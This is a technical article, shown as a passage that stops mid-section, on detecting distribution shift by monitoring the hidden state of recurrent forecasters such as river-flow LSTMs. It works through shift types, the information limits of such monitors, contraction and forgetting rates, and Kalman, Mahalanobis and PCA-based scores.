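# Monitoring a recurrent forecaster's hidden state for distribution shift

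## Recurrent forecasters, distribution shift and the case for watching the hidden state

A recurrent forecaster is a model that updates an internal vector, the hidden state, at each time step and predicts from it. The hidden state summarises the data the model has received so far. Distribution shift is a lasting difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data in use. It can make forecasts much less accurate without triggering an error message. To monitor the hidden state for such a shift, an operator reduces it to one number at each step, learns how that number normally varies, and treats departures from that pattern as a warning.

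### What a river forecaster carries from day to day

River flow is a good example because it depends on weather long past. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global model of daily river flow built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, the model takes five weather values a day: solar radiation, thermal radiation, surface pressure, air temperature and precipitation. It also takes 203 fixed attributes of the catchment, such as its slope, soil and land cover, but not the river's measured flow. So on a dry day after a wet month, that day's inputs don't show that the ground is full of water. Any information the model uses about wet soil or lying snow must come from earlier days, through its hidden state of 1,024 numbers.

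One day's update has the form

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

where x_t stands for today's inputs, h_(t-1) for yesterday's hidden state and f for a function whose weights the model learned in training. A further learned function reads the forecast from h_t. In the oldest of the common designs, the Elman network, f multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range.

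Plain recurrent networks tend to lose old information quickly, so the two most widely used designs add gates to prevent this. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies element by element with another vector. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a separate cell state for longer memory. A forget gate scales down the old cell state, an input gate scales the new material added to it, and an output gate controls how much of the result appears in h_t. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state, and a single update gate sets the mix of old state and new material. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 keeps 37% of a stored value after 100 days, while one that stays at 0.9 keeps 4% after 30 days.

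AIFL also processes only a 180-day window, the last ten days of which are the forecast, so weather from before the window cannot affect its hidden state. Taccari and colleagues tried a 365-day window and gained almost no accuracy. This suggests that 180 days is enough for forecasting, but it is little evidence that 180 days is enough for monitoring, since a drift that takes two years to unfold does not fit inside the window.

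### Which forecasters carry such a state

*RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) notes that operational river models still rely mainly on recurrence. In June 2026, an upgraded LSTM was powering the real-time forecasts on Google's public Flood Hub, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026). Google developed the software internally and tested it with partners that included the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute. Nearing and Cohen report that the forecasts were comparable in quality to those of traditional, locally calibrated models. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) reports that, over 1,223 test basins, Google's upgrade added six days of reliable forecast where the river has a gauge and one day where it has none. ECMWF shows AIFL forecasts for about 20,000 stations on a public map, which Tazi, Grafberger and colleagues, in *The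 Future of Hydrology*, label as operational model data.

Outside hydrology, many recent forecasters are foundation models, which developers pre-train on a large and varied collection of series and users apply to new series without retraining. Transformers, which process a stretch of history in parallel through a mechanism called attention, dominate this group, as *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The exception is TiRex, a model with 35 million parameters built on an extended LSTM. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it the first recurrent foundation model for time series and, as of July 2026, the only one. State-space models, a related family, also update an internal vector along a sequence. *RiverMamba* (2026) applies one to global river discharge, but its blocks link places along the river network as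 well as days, so its internal vectors are not simply a running summary of one catchment.

An operator can monitor a transformer's internal activations, but a transformer has no single vector that passes from one day's update to the next. RiverFormer, the transformer of Ozer and colleagues, splits a year of weather into 91 four-day patches, encodes each patch and keeps all the encodings, so that each forecast day can draw on different parts of the year. On the Nash–Sutcliffe scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the river's average flow, its median score was 0.59, against 0.54 for a recurrent model retrained on the same data. If hydrologists switch to transformers, methods that depend on a carried state will apply to fewer models.

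### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while their relation to the target stays the same, as when winters become wetter over an otherwise unchanged catchment. Taccari and colleagues had to deal with a less clear-cut case when developing AIFL. River models are usually trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, but a live model has to run on the output of a weather forecasting system. They compared precipitation from the two sources in 2,003 basins using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. The median distance was small, at 4.5% of average wet-day precipitation, but it was above 11.9% in a tenth of the basins and reached 63.8% in the worst. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, the model trained only on reanalysis persistently overestimated the flow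 until they trained it further on archived weather forecasts.

Strictly, only part of that is covariate shift. Where the forecasting system overstates rain, a given rainfall figure now corresponds to less water in the river, so the relation between input and target has also changed, which is concept shift. A new dam upstream is a purer case, because the same rain falls on the same hills but the flow at the gauge is different. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) gives retail examples of both. A promotion that used to be rare becomes common (covariate shift), or warm weather stops lifting ice cream sales because a cheaper rival has opened (concept shift). It also distinguishes label drift, a change in the distribution of the target.

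A single anomaly is none of these because it does not last. Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024. The weather forecast issued on 27 December 2023 predicted very little rain over one small catchment, and the AIFL run that used it missed the flood peak. Other runs, from as early as six days before the peak, showed the flood clearly. If an update to the weather model had made every later forecast too dry, the same bad input would have marked the start of a distribution shift.

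When data first depart from the forecast, it may be impossible to tell a temporary anomaly from a lasting shift. Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski (2020), in *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems*, describe this problem in an Amazon system that used DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, to predict staff attendance at warehouses. Their filter compared each week's actual attendance with the forecast and treated any value too far off as missing. When one site closed for a week, the filter cut the average error from 0.19 to 0.04. But it would also have discarded the first weeks of a permanent change, and the model would then never have learned the new pattern. They therefore treated any anomaly that went on too long as a real change, though someone still had to flag the long ones by hand. Since the two cases differ in duration, a monitor meant for lasting shifts has to wait to see whether a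 change persists.

### Inputs, errors or the hidden state

An operator who wants a warning can look at the data going in, at the mistakes coming out or at the vector in between.

Inputs are available immediately, and monitoring them requires no knowledge of the model. Among other measures, Alam and colleagues use the population stability index. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. If wet days go from 30% of the record to 40%, the index is about 0.04. Such measures can reveal covariate shift before any forecast has gone wrong. However, they can't detect the effect of the new dam, because it doesn't change the weather, and they give the same weight to a change that ruins the forecast as to one that doesn't affect it.

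Forecast errors, by contrast, measure harm directly, whatever its cause, so they reflect the effect of the dam. But nobody can score a ten-day forecast until ten days have passed, and in many places nobody can score it at all. Of the 18,588 gauges in AIFL's training set, only 2,003 had continuous flow records for 2021 to 2024. Much of that gap exists because the shared archive is updated slowly, and some local agencies will have newer data. Still, anyone relying on the archive cannot track forecast errors at about 89% of the gauges.

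Forecast errors are noisy even when the true values arrive promptly. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) monitors the errors of an LSTM that predicts the load on cloud computing machines four minutes ahead, so the true load is known soon after each forecast. The monitor averages up to 20 of the most recent errors and compares that average with the mean error on validation data, a stretch held back from training. If the recent average is higher, the monitor triggers one small training step.

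An earlier prototype used a more conventional threshold, the validation mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It never fired under any of the four kinds of drift that Miao and colleagues injected because, by their figures, the drift typically raised the error by only about 0.005, while the standard deviation of the errors was about 0.03. If successive errors were independent, an average of 20 would have a standard error of about 0.007, which is larger than the increase. The increase would reach three standard errors only with an average of more than 300 observations, and the whole test ran for 301 steps.

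With the margin removed, the monitor no longer stayed silent. When the scale of the data suddenly rose 1.5-fold halfway through the test, it fired 42 times, and the average error fell from 0.1776 to 0.1674. Updating the model at every step would have brought the error to 0.1641. It is less clear how much the monitor was detecting, because it also fired 35 times on the same data with no injected drift. Miao and colleagues attribute those alarms to mild natural drift. In support of this, the updates reduced the error slightly, and the monitor stayed silent on a second data set without injected drift. But an average of recent errors will often rise above its own long-run mean when nothing has changed. False alarms hardly matter if each one triggers a single training step, but they would matter a good deal if a hydrologist had to investigate each one. The monitor was also slow to detect gradual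 drift, reacting 30 to 50 steps after it began in the cases that Miao and colleagues inspected.

A system that combines several monitors may still have to wait for actual outcomes before it can raise an alarm. DriftGuard, the retail system of Alam and colleagues, runs four detectors, none of which uses a hidden state, and raises an alarm when at least three agree. One detector tests the inputs. The other three need actual sales. One of them tracks the size of recent errors, another uses a small neural network to look for odd patterns in the residuals (the gaps between forecast and actual sales), and the third applies CUSUM, a running sum of deviations, to the same residuals. The system therefore cannot raise an alarm on the inputs alone. Alam and colleagues report that the ensemble caught 98% of the drifts they injected into retail data, with a median delay of five days.

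The hidden state is available as soon as the inputs are, but it can reflect only changes that appear in those inputs. AIFL computes its state from weather and fixed attributes only, so the new dam does not change the state, and no monitor of that state could detect it. DeepAR, by contrast, feeds past values of the target back into the network. In forecasters that do this, a change in the target reaches the state one step later.

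### The case for the state, and a suspicion

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue for monitoring the hidden state in rainfall forecasting. Forecasters usually trigger a warning when predicted rain crosses a threshold. Foo and Chang object that this discards information in the evolving hidden state, which may begin to change before local rainfall crosses any threshold. Their argument and the wider case for such monitors depend on four testable claims.

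The simplest argument for a hidden-state monitor is that, by construction, it needs no labels (observed outcomes) while it is running. Setting it up, however, requires someone to find a calibration period believed to be free of shift, and that belief may rest on observed outcomes.

The hidden state is also supposed to combine many channels. Warm air and heavy rain may each be ordinary for March, but together, on top of deep snow, they can produce a flood unlike any in the training data. Five separate monitors on five weather variables would miss this combination, while the recurrent update mixes all five variables at every step. But AIFL turns five daily numbers into a state of 1,024 numbers, so monitoring depends on the score, the single number that the operator computes from that state.

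The hidden state also keeps a memory of earlier inputs, so the effects of thirty slightly dry days can add up in it even when no single day looks wrong. How far back this memory reaches depends on the gates and the input window. Foo and Chang's rainfall forecaster uses a 30-day input window, so a dry spell that builds over a whole season lies mostly outside that window, and the state misses most of it unless it carries over from one window to the next.

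The most interesting claim is that the hidden state keeps the information that matters to the forecast. Because training adjusts the state's update to support good predictions, a change in an irrelevant channel should barely move the state, while a change that affects the forecast should move it a lot. If so, the state already weights the inputs by their relevance, which an operator would otherwise have to do by hand. But the state can also miss a shift, because training does not push it to preserve a signal that never varied in the training data, and a new kind of shift may well appear in such a signal. Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, raises the more basic difficulty that a user cannot know when to trust the state as a summary without a theory of whether it settles down, and to what.

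One objection to all four claims is that a monitor of the raw inputs might do as well. Once training has fixed the weights, the hidden state is a function of the inputs in its window, so it contains nothing about the world that those inputs do not. Its only possible advantage is convenience, if it summarizes the inputs better than a statistic an operator would think to build. A running total of rainfall also has memory and takes one line of code, so a hidden-state monitor should be compared with an input monitor that has a similar memory and the same rate of false alarms. Foo and Chang ran something close to this comparison on one drought in each of four regions, using an index of accumulated rainfall. Their hidden-state alarm came well ahead of the index in Texas but hardly ahead of it in Taiwan.

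## How a change in the data reaches the hidden state

A trained network computes its hidden state from its inputs by a fixed rule, so a drought or a faulty rain gauge can change the state only by changing those inputs. A monitor of the state therefore cannot detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. When the inputs do change, how far and how fast the state moves depends largely on how quickly the influence of earlier inputs fades.

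### The ceiling that the inputs set

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes the limit exact: passing data through a fixed function cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Write P for the distribution of input histories before a change and Q for their distribution afterwards, and let P_h and Q_h be the distributions of the hidden state that they produce. Then

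D(Q_h, P_h) ≤ D(Q, P)

for a whole family of measures D, among them the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance. Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and "the alarm goes off today" is such an event. Suppose an alarm goes off by chance on 1% of normal days, and the total variation distance between the old and new input histories is 0.3. After the change, the alarm can go off on a given day with a probability of at most 31%, whatever score the operator computes from the state.

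The hidden state falls short of this upper limit when the network discards something that changed, and the loss may not be obvious. For example, a state that responds only to the sum of solar and thermal radiation does not change if one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

The extreme case is concept shift with unchanged inputs, as with the new dam. P and Q are then equal, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about input monitors, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes it about any detector that works without observed outcomes.

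This limit only partly applies to forecasters that read past values of their own target, such as DeepAR. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2026) studies another such forecaster, an LSTM that predicts a California building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from its use over the previous 96 hours.

The inequality compares the best possible tests, which nobody can build without knowing in advance what the shift will look like. A state monitor may therefore still outperform the input monitor that an operator actually uses.

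### A single linear unit, worked through

The smallest useful example is a network with one unit and no squashing function:

h_t = 0.9 h_(t-1) + 0.1 x_t

Let the inputs be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Substituting the equation into itself gives

h_t = 0.1 (x_t + 0.9 x_(t-1) + 0.81 x_(t-2) + ...)

so the state is a weighted average of all past inputs, in which each weight is nine tenths of the one before. Its variance is 0.01 / (1 − 0.81), or 0.053, which makes its standard deviation 0.23.

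Suppose that every input from some day on is higher by 0.5. After n steps the mean state has risen by 0.5 (1 − 0.9^n) from its starting value of zero. It covers half the distance in about seven steps and eventually settles at 0.5. This shift is 2.2 standard deviations of the state but only half a standard deviation of a single input, because averaging cancels much of the noise and leaves the shift intact.

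| Steps since the shift | Mean state | Shift in the state, in standard deviations | Shift in the plain average of all inputs since the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| 22 | 0.45 | 1.96 | 2.35 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 2.16 | 3.32 |

The last column shows the best possible result from the inputs when the day the shift began is known. The hidden state never does better, as the data-processing inequality requires. It comes closest after one or two weeks of daily data. The gap then widens because the state starts to lose information about shifted inputs that a plain average would keep. In practice nobody knows the starting day, and a monitor that has to search for it loses some of the advantage.

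Part of the information loss comes from looking at one state at a time. In this unit, h_(t-1) and h_t together determine x_t exactly, so the full sequence of states contains all the information in the inputs. A score that uses successive states, such as the backward defect, can therefore in principle use information that a single state lacks.

A weight of 0.9 is a compromise between sensitivity and speed. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the same shift grows to 7.1 standard deviations, but the state takes 69 steps to move halfway to its new level. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the state moves halfway in one step, but the shift grows to only 0.87 standard deviations.

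Other changes in the data alter the spread of the hidden state but not its mean, so a monitor that tracks only the mean would miss them. If the standard deviation of the inputs doubles while their mean stays at 0, the standard deviation of the state also doubles, from 0.23 to 0.46. Greater persistence in the inputs has a similar effect. If each day's input becomes correlated with the previous day's at 0.5, while the distribution on any single day stays the same, the standard deviation of the state rises from 0.23 to 0.37, because wet and dry days now come in runs and cancel less. An index that compares only the overall share of wet days would not detect this change.

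Quality engineers have used this formula since the 1950s, as the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) control chart. They plot the average and investigate when it crosses a limit, often three standard deviations. With that limit, the shifted unit would be over it on about one day in five once it had settled. Chang mentions that a linear unit with a constant rate is an average of this kind. A hidden state with 1,024 units is loosely comparable to a large bank of EWMA charts with different memories and different mixtures of inputs, except that training set the memories and mixtures for forecasting. An EWMA chart of the raw inputs is therefore a natural baseline for any hidden-state monitor.

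### Contraction and fading memory

The linear unit forgets at a rate of exactly 0.9 a step. The equivalent condition for a nonlinear network is contraction: for any input x and any two states h and h′,

||f(h, x) − f(h′, x)|| ≤ ρ ||h − h′||

where ρ, the contraction factor, is below 1. Two copies of the network that start in different states and then receive the same inputs are at most ρ^n of their original distance apart after n steps. In an Elman network with the usual tanh squashing function, it is enough that the recurrent weight matrix has a norm below 1, meaning that it shortens every vector it multiplies.

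Several related ideas describe how the hidden state depends on past inputs. Many of them come from reservoir computing, which trains only the readout and leaves the recurrent part random. A network has the echo state property if exactly one sequence of states fits each input history. It has fading memory if input histories that agree closely in the recent past lead to nearly the same state, however much they differ long ago. Researchers have often treated these properties as interchangeable. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) shows that some of them imply others only under extra conditions, and that earlier proofs obtained them all at once by assuming some form of contraction.

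*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) notes that a system can forget its inputs geometrically yet remain sensitive to its initial state. A network would behave this way if one unit copied its own previous value at every step. An operator who restarted it from a different state would then see a permanent offset in the monitor's score, even though the weather had not changed.

In *State-space fading memory*, Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting with a memory kernel, a weight that falls towards zero with the age of an input. For any two input histories, they multiply the gap between them at each past moment by the weight for its age. The largest weighted gap limits how far apart the two outputs can be, once the effect of different starting states has died away. The kernel gives only an upper limit, so a system may forget faster than its kernel suggests.

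Two consequences matter for monitoring. First, if two input histories converge, so do the outputs. After a storm like Henk, the weather returns to its usual pattern and the state does too, but after a lasting shift the state stays displaced. Second, periodic inputs produce periodic outputs, so a yearly cycle in the weather gives the state a yearly cycle, and a state that is normal in January may be abnormal in July.

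Bainier and colleagues also extend a theorem that Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua proved in 1985. By this theorem, a linear system followed by a fixed nonlinear readout can approximate a large class of fading-memory systems as closely as desired. The theorem covers systems that meet a stability condition closely related to contraction, provided their inputs are bounded. The linear unit is therefore a better guide to real networks than it first appears, although the approximation may need many such units.

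### How long the state takes to settle

Chang uses contraction to estimate how fast the state adapts when one stable regime gives way to another at time T. Let m be the mean state under the new regime. The expected distance from it then satisfies

E||h_t − m|| ≤ ρ^(t−T) (Δ + δ) + σ

Here Δ is the distance between the old and new mean states, δ limits how far the state was, on average, from the old mean at the moment of the change, and σ is the average distance from the new mean once the state has settled. The idea is to compare the real network with an imaginary copy that has always lived under the new regime and receives the same inputs from T onwards. Contraction shrinks the gap between the two by a factor of ρ at each step. The imaginary copy still wanders around its own mean, which accounts for σ. (This simple argument leaves one further term, which dies away at the same rate.)

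Suppose ρ is 0.9, Δ is ten times σ and δ is negligible. The first term falls to the size of σ when 0.9^n = 0.1, which takes about 22 steps. Chang's shortcut, log(Δ/σ)/(1 − ρ), gives 23. In the linear unit with the shift of 0.5, Δ is only 2.7 times σ, so the fall takes about 10 steps. If ρ is 0.99 and Δ is again ten times σ, it takes about 229 steps, which is more than seven months of daily data.

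The bound is on the distance to the new mean, so its implications for an alarm depend on what the alarm's score measures. A score that measures distance from the old mean grows as the state settles and stays high while the shift lasts. A score that measures step-to-step movement is unusual mainly during the transition. With ρ at 0.9 and daily data, that leaves roughly three weeks to detect the shift, after which the score could return to its normal range even though the shift continued.

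Chang assumes that the mean state moves by at most a constant times the change in the input mean, but this bound also allows the state to hardly move at all. Monitoring requires a lower bound on how far a harmful shift moves the state, and contraction cannot provide one.

### Measured forgetting

Chang tested the forgetting rate directly by feeding each of 500 artificial input sequences to two copies of an Elman network, one starting from zero and the other from a random state. Chang had frozen the recurrent weights during training to keep their norm at exactly 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Chang recorded the average distance between the two states over 80 steps.

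With norms of 0.3 and 0.5, the distance fell below 2% of its step-1 value by step 4. With a norm of 0.9, it did so by step 7. The fitted rate in that case was 0.465 per step, about half the bound of 0.9. If the distance had been multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it would have taken until step 39 to fall below 2%.

Chang attributes the extra speed to saturation, because tanh is flatter away from zero and so compresses differences between states that are already large. The weight matrix alone could also explain it. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector in a single step, whereas its largest eigenvalue determines how fast repeated multiplication shrinks vectors in the long run. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, that eigenvalue is about half the norm. If the frozen weights came from an ordinary random initialisation, one would expect a rate near 0.45 even without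 saturation. Rates of about half the norm would also explain the four steps in the other two networks. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The norm is a poor estimate of how long a network remembers, which matters because a network that forgets quickly is less sensitive to a shift. In a linear unit, the shift of 0.5 would amount to 2.2 standard deviations at a rate of 0.9 but only 0.83 at a rate of 0.465. Any operator with access to the weights can test a forecaster's memory with little compute by running two copies on the same data from different starting states and seeing how soon they agree.

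Chang's results on real data are harder to interpret. In recordings of people who switch between activities such as walking and sitting, the distance from the mean state of the new activity fell from about 4.0 to about 2.0 at the first step. It then fell slowly to about 1.3 over the rest of a 128-step window, with a fitted rate of 0.998 a step. The network almost certainly forgets faster than this, because Chang had capped the norm of the recurrent weights at 0.99, and forgetting must be at least that fast. The fitted rate is probably slower because the fit covers the whole distance, including σ, the part that never decays. Chang attributes the initial drop to new input overriding the old state, but restarting the network at the beginning of each window could produce a similar drop.

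### A worst-case limit for an LSTM

In an LSTM the gates change at every step, so no single matrix norm describes the forgetting. Termehchi and colleagues get around this by replacing the trained network with a linear approximation. They record its cell and hidden states as it runs and fit

s_t = A s_(t-1) + B x_t

by least squares, where s_t stacks all the states into one vector. They represent a shift as a disturbance d_t added to each input. The resulting displacement of the state follows the same equation with d_t in place of x_t, so the matrices A and B determine how any such shift spreads. The largest amplification over all frequencies of disturbance gives the worst case. The total squared displacement of the top layer's hidden state is at most the square of that gain times the total squared disturbance.

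The gain describes the worst case, which for the linear unit is a lasting shift. A constant disturbance passes through in full, since 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, while one that changes sign at every step shrinks to 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5% of its size. For a lasting shift, however, the theorem gives only a loose bound on the displacement at any single step. A shift of 0.5 that lasts 96 steps has a total squared size of 24, so the theorem allows a displacement of up to √24, or about 4.9, at any one step, although the true displacement never exceeds 0.5.

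Termehchi and colleagues used the electricity data to test their limit on forecast error, which builds on this result. The increase in error stayed below the limit in every test. But two of the three kinds of disturbance in the main test were random from hour to hour and centred on zero, which is closer to added noise than to a lasting change of level. Their analysis also covers what they call concept drift, but only in cases where the inputs change too.

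The stacked state had 512 dimensions, but only about 50 directions in it responded appreciably to the input. A monitoring score that weights all 512 equally would put most of its weight on directions that barely move.

Termehchi and colleagues also added a feedback term that counteracts the displacement of the hidden state when a shift corrupts the inputs but leaves the true outcome unchanged. It cut the mean squared error under shift by 75% for disturbances of fixed size and by 59% for disturbances of varying size. However, holding the state steady under a shift also leaves less change for a state monitor to detect.

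### Where these results stop applying

Contraction fails when a forget gate stays close to 1. Chang treats the largest forget-gate value as the contraction factor of an LSTM's cell state, and warns against using the theory unmodified when any gate saturates, which often happens in series with slow trends. Even a largest value below 1 does not quite guarantee contraction, because the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so two copies of the network in different states will have different gate values.

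We should expect the problem in river forecasting, where snow and groundwater make a long memory useful. With a gate at 0.999 and daily data, a tenfold displacement takes more than six years to settle. With a gate at exactly 1, the cell adds up its inputs and never settles. If the linear unit kept all of its old state and still added 0.1 x_t, its standard deviation would be 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 400, even with no change in the data. A monitor calibrated on the first 100 steps would eventually raise false alarms.

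Saturation also makes extreme inputs hard to detect in the hidden state. A tanh unit's output rises by 0.76 when the weighted sum entering it goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.004 when the sum goes from 3 to 4. If the heaviest rain in the training data already pushes a unit close to its limit, rain twice as heavy barely changes the unit's output. An operator who also checks the raw inputs against their historical range would catch the heavier rain immediately.

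Many forecasters reset their hidden state regularly. AIFL does so for each 180-day window, and the electricity LSTM does so for each forecast, which uses 96 hours of data. The reset removes part of the signal if the network forgets slowly. In a linear unit with a rate of 0.99, a 96-step window reduces the eventual effect of the 0.5 shift from 7.1 standard deviations to 4.7. The reset makes no practical difference in a network that forgets quickly, because at a rate of 0.9 nothing noticeable survives 180 steps.

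One advantage of resets is that a cell that adds up its inputs cannot wander for longer than the window. Resets also mean that the network does not compute one day's final state from the previous day's. The two states are usually similar because consecutive 180-day windows share 179 days, but Chang's bound applies only to steps within a window, not to the change between final states. The final state has fully adjusted to a new regime by the time that regime has lasted 180 days, whatever the gates do, because the window then contains no older data.

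## Scores computed from the hidden state of an ordinary forecaster

Once a shift has moved the hidden state, an operator still has to recognise that the new state is unusual. The usual method for a trained forecaster is to run it over a calibration period, store a summary of its hidden states, and score each new state against that summary. An older test from control engineering is similar but needs no calibration period.

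### The Kalman filter's built-in test

The Kalman filter, published in 1960, estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It assumes a linear model

s_t = A s_(t-1) + w_t
y_t = C s_t + v_t

where s_t is the true state, y_t is the measurement, and w_t and v_t are Gaussian noise with known covariances. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement. The innovation, e_t, is the gap between the measurement and that prediction, and the model also gives its covariance, S_t. If the model is right, the quantity

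e_t^T S_t^(-1) e_t

has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured variable, and innovations at different times are independent. Statisticians call this a known null distribution: the operator knows in advance how the score behaves when nothing has changed. Suppose the filter predicts a river level of 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gauge reads 2.7. The innovation is 3.5 standard deviations, its square is 12.25, and a value that large should turn up about once in 2,000 steps.

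The linear unit with a rate of 0.9 can take the same form:

h_t = h_(t-1) + 0.1 (x_t − h_(t-1))

If the old state is the prediction of the new input, the bracket is the innovation, and the state moves by a tenth of it. This unit is the same as a settled Kalman filter for a slowly wandering level measured with noise, provided that the noise in the level and the noise in the measurements have the right ratio.

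A network trained only for point forecasts has no equivalent of S_t. Training brings its forecasts close to the outcomes but does little to constrain how its hidden states are distributed. In a linear network, for example, doubling the input weights and halving the readout weights would double every hidden state and leave every forecast unchanged. The operator therefore has to measure the normal range of any score computed from the state, because no formula can give it.

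Several detectors reproduce part of the Kalman test using forecasts rather than states. *ODE* (2016) describes an LSTM detector for machine sensors that fits a Gaussian distribution to the forecast errors on normal data. *An Approximate Bayesian Long Short-Term Memory Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2017) treats the network's weights as uncertain, which gives each forecast a covariance, and applies the chi-square test. The recurrent model in *Anomaly Detection at Scale* (2020) outputs a probability distribution for the next value. All three must wait for the observed value, and their theoretical false alarm rates hold only if the predicted distribution is correct. Chang has the same reservation about Bayesian state-space models.

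*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, 2026) restores a known null distribution in the hidden space by forcing the latent state to follow prescribed dynamics. This requires a specially trained model, so it does not help with a forecaster already in service.

### Mahalanobis distance

The most direct substitute keeps the Kalman formula but replaces the innovation with the hidden state, and the theoretical covariance with one estimated from the calibration period:

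D²(h) = (h − μ)^T Σ^(-1) (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the calibration states and Σ is their covariance matrix. The operator stores μ and the inverse of Σ. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the mean relative to how much the calibration states vary in that direction.

Take a state of two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. One might rise with soil moisture and the other with groundwater. Today's state is (1.5, −1.5). Each number on its own is unremarkable, since a normal day is at least that far from the mean about 13% of the time. For the pair,

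D² = (1.5² + 1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 8.55 / 0.19 = 45

so the distance is 6.7. If the states were Gaussian, a normal day would exceed it about twice in ten billion. The state (1.5, 1.5) has a D² of only 2.4. The two numbers normally rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of just 0.45, and today it is 3.

A monitor that checks each number separately would miss this. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) builds a detector on Google's TimesFM, which forecasts each measured channel separately and gives a variance for each but no correlations between them. That detector would also miss any fault that shows up only when two channels are considered together.

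The main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance is that Σ is hard to estimate. A state of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 distinct variances and covariances, while ten years of daily data provide only 3,650 states, many of them nearly identical to the day before. The estimate therefore fits the calibration period too closely. Even with 50 dimensions and 100 independent Gaussian states, the average D² is 49.5 on the calibration states but about 104 on new states from the same distribution. An operator who set the alarm limit on the data used to fit Σ would get many false alarms.

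*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compares such scores in a robot's learned model of its surroundings. The Mahalanobis distance on the latent states detected unfamiliar cases better than any other score, including plain Euclidean distance, but it was also prone to overfitting the calibration set.

The problem is worse when the state hardly moves in some directions, as in most directions of the electricity LSTM of Termehchi and colleagues. Mahalanobis distance divides by the tiny variances in those directions, so a little numerical noise there can raise the score more than a real shift such as a drought. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it.

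The operator also cannot rely on chi-square tables to set the limit. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026) found that the critical distance in rocket engine data was often 30% or 40% above the Gaussian value. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, lists the assumption of a roughly elliptical cloud as a main limitation of the score. Seasonal data can violate that assumption badly. If the state moves around a ring over the year, its mean lies in the empty middle, so a state at the mean would score zero even though no such state has ever occurred. Using a separate mean for each season would fix this but would leave fewer calibration states for each.

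The most detailed test of this score on recurrent states uses an untrained network. In *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026) fed recordings of toy cars into a random recurrent network of 64 units and computed the Mahalanobis distance of its states from those of 7,000 normal recordings. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.901 on 248 test recordings. The benchmark's reference autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, reached 0.903 but used nearly six times as much arithmetic.

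Those figures come from scoring only the final state of each recording. When Angioli and colleagues averaged the score over every step, the AUROC fell to 0.878, probably because the network starts from zero and its early states mostly reflect that starting value. A river model that resets its state for each window has the same warm-up period, so an operator should leave each window's first states out of the score.

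A trained LSTM detector scored only 0.753 in the same comparison, but it used default settings, while the random network's settings were tuned. The task was also to spot faulty recordings rather than a lasting shift. Still, if random weights can produce a state worth monitoring, a good result from a forecaster's state doesn't prove that training it to forecast helped. A random recurrent network on the same inputs is an easy control to run alongside the moving-average chart.

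### Distance from a subspace and from past states

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids inverting a large matrix. It finds the k directions in which the calibration states vary most, and the score is whatever part of a new state those directions cannot reproduce:

R²(h) = ||h − μ||² − ||V^T (h − μ)||²

The operator stores μ and the matrix V, whose columns are the k main directions. In the two-number example with k = 1, the main direction is the diagonal along which both numbers rise together. The state (1.5, −1.5) is perpendicular to this diagonal and gets R = 2.1, again 6.7 times the normal standard deviation in that perpendicular direction. The state (5, 5) gets R = 0, although each number is five standard deviations from its mean. The error therefore misses any shift that only moves the state further along the main directions, as a record drought might. The Mahalanobis distance of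 (5, 5) is 5.1, so the two scores complement each other.

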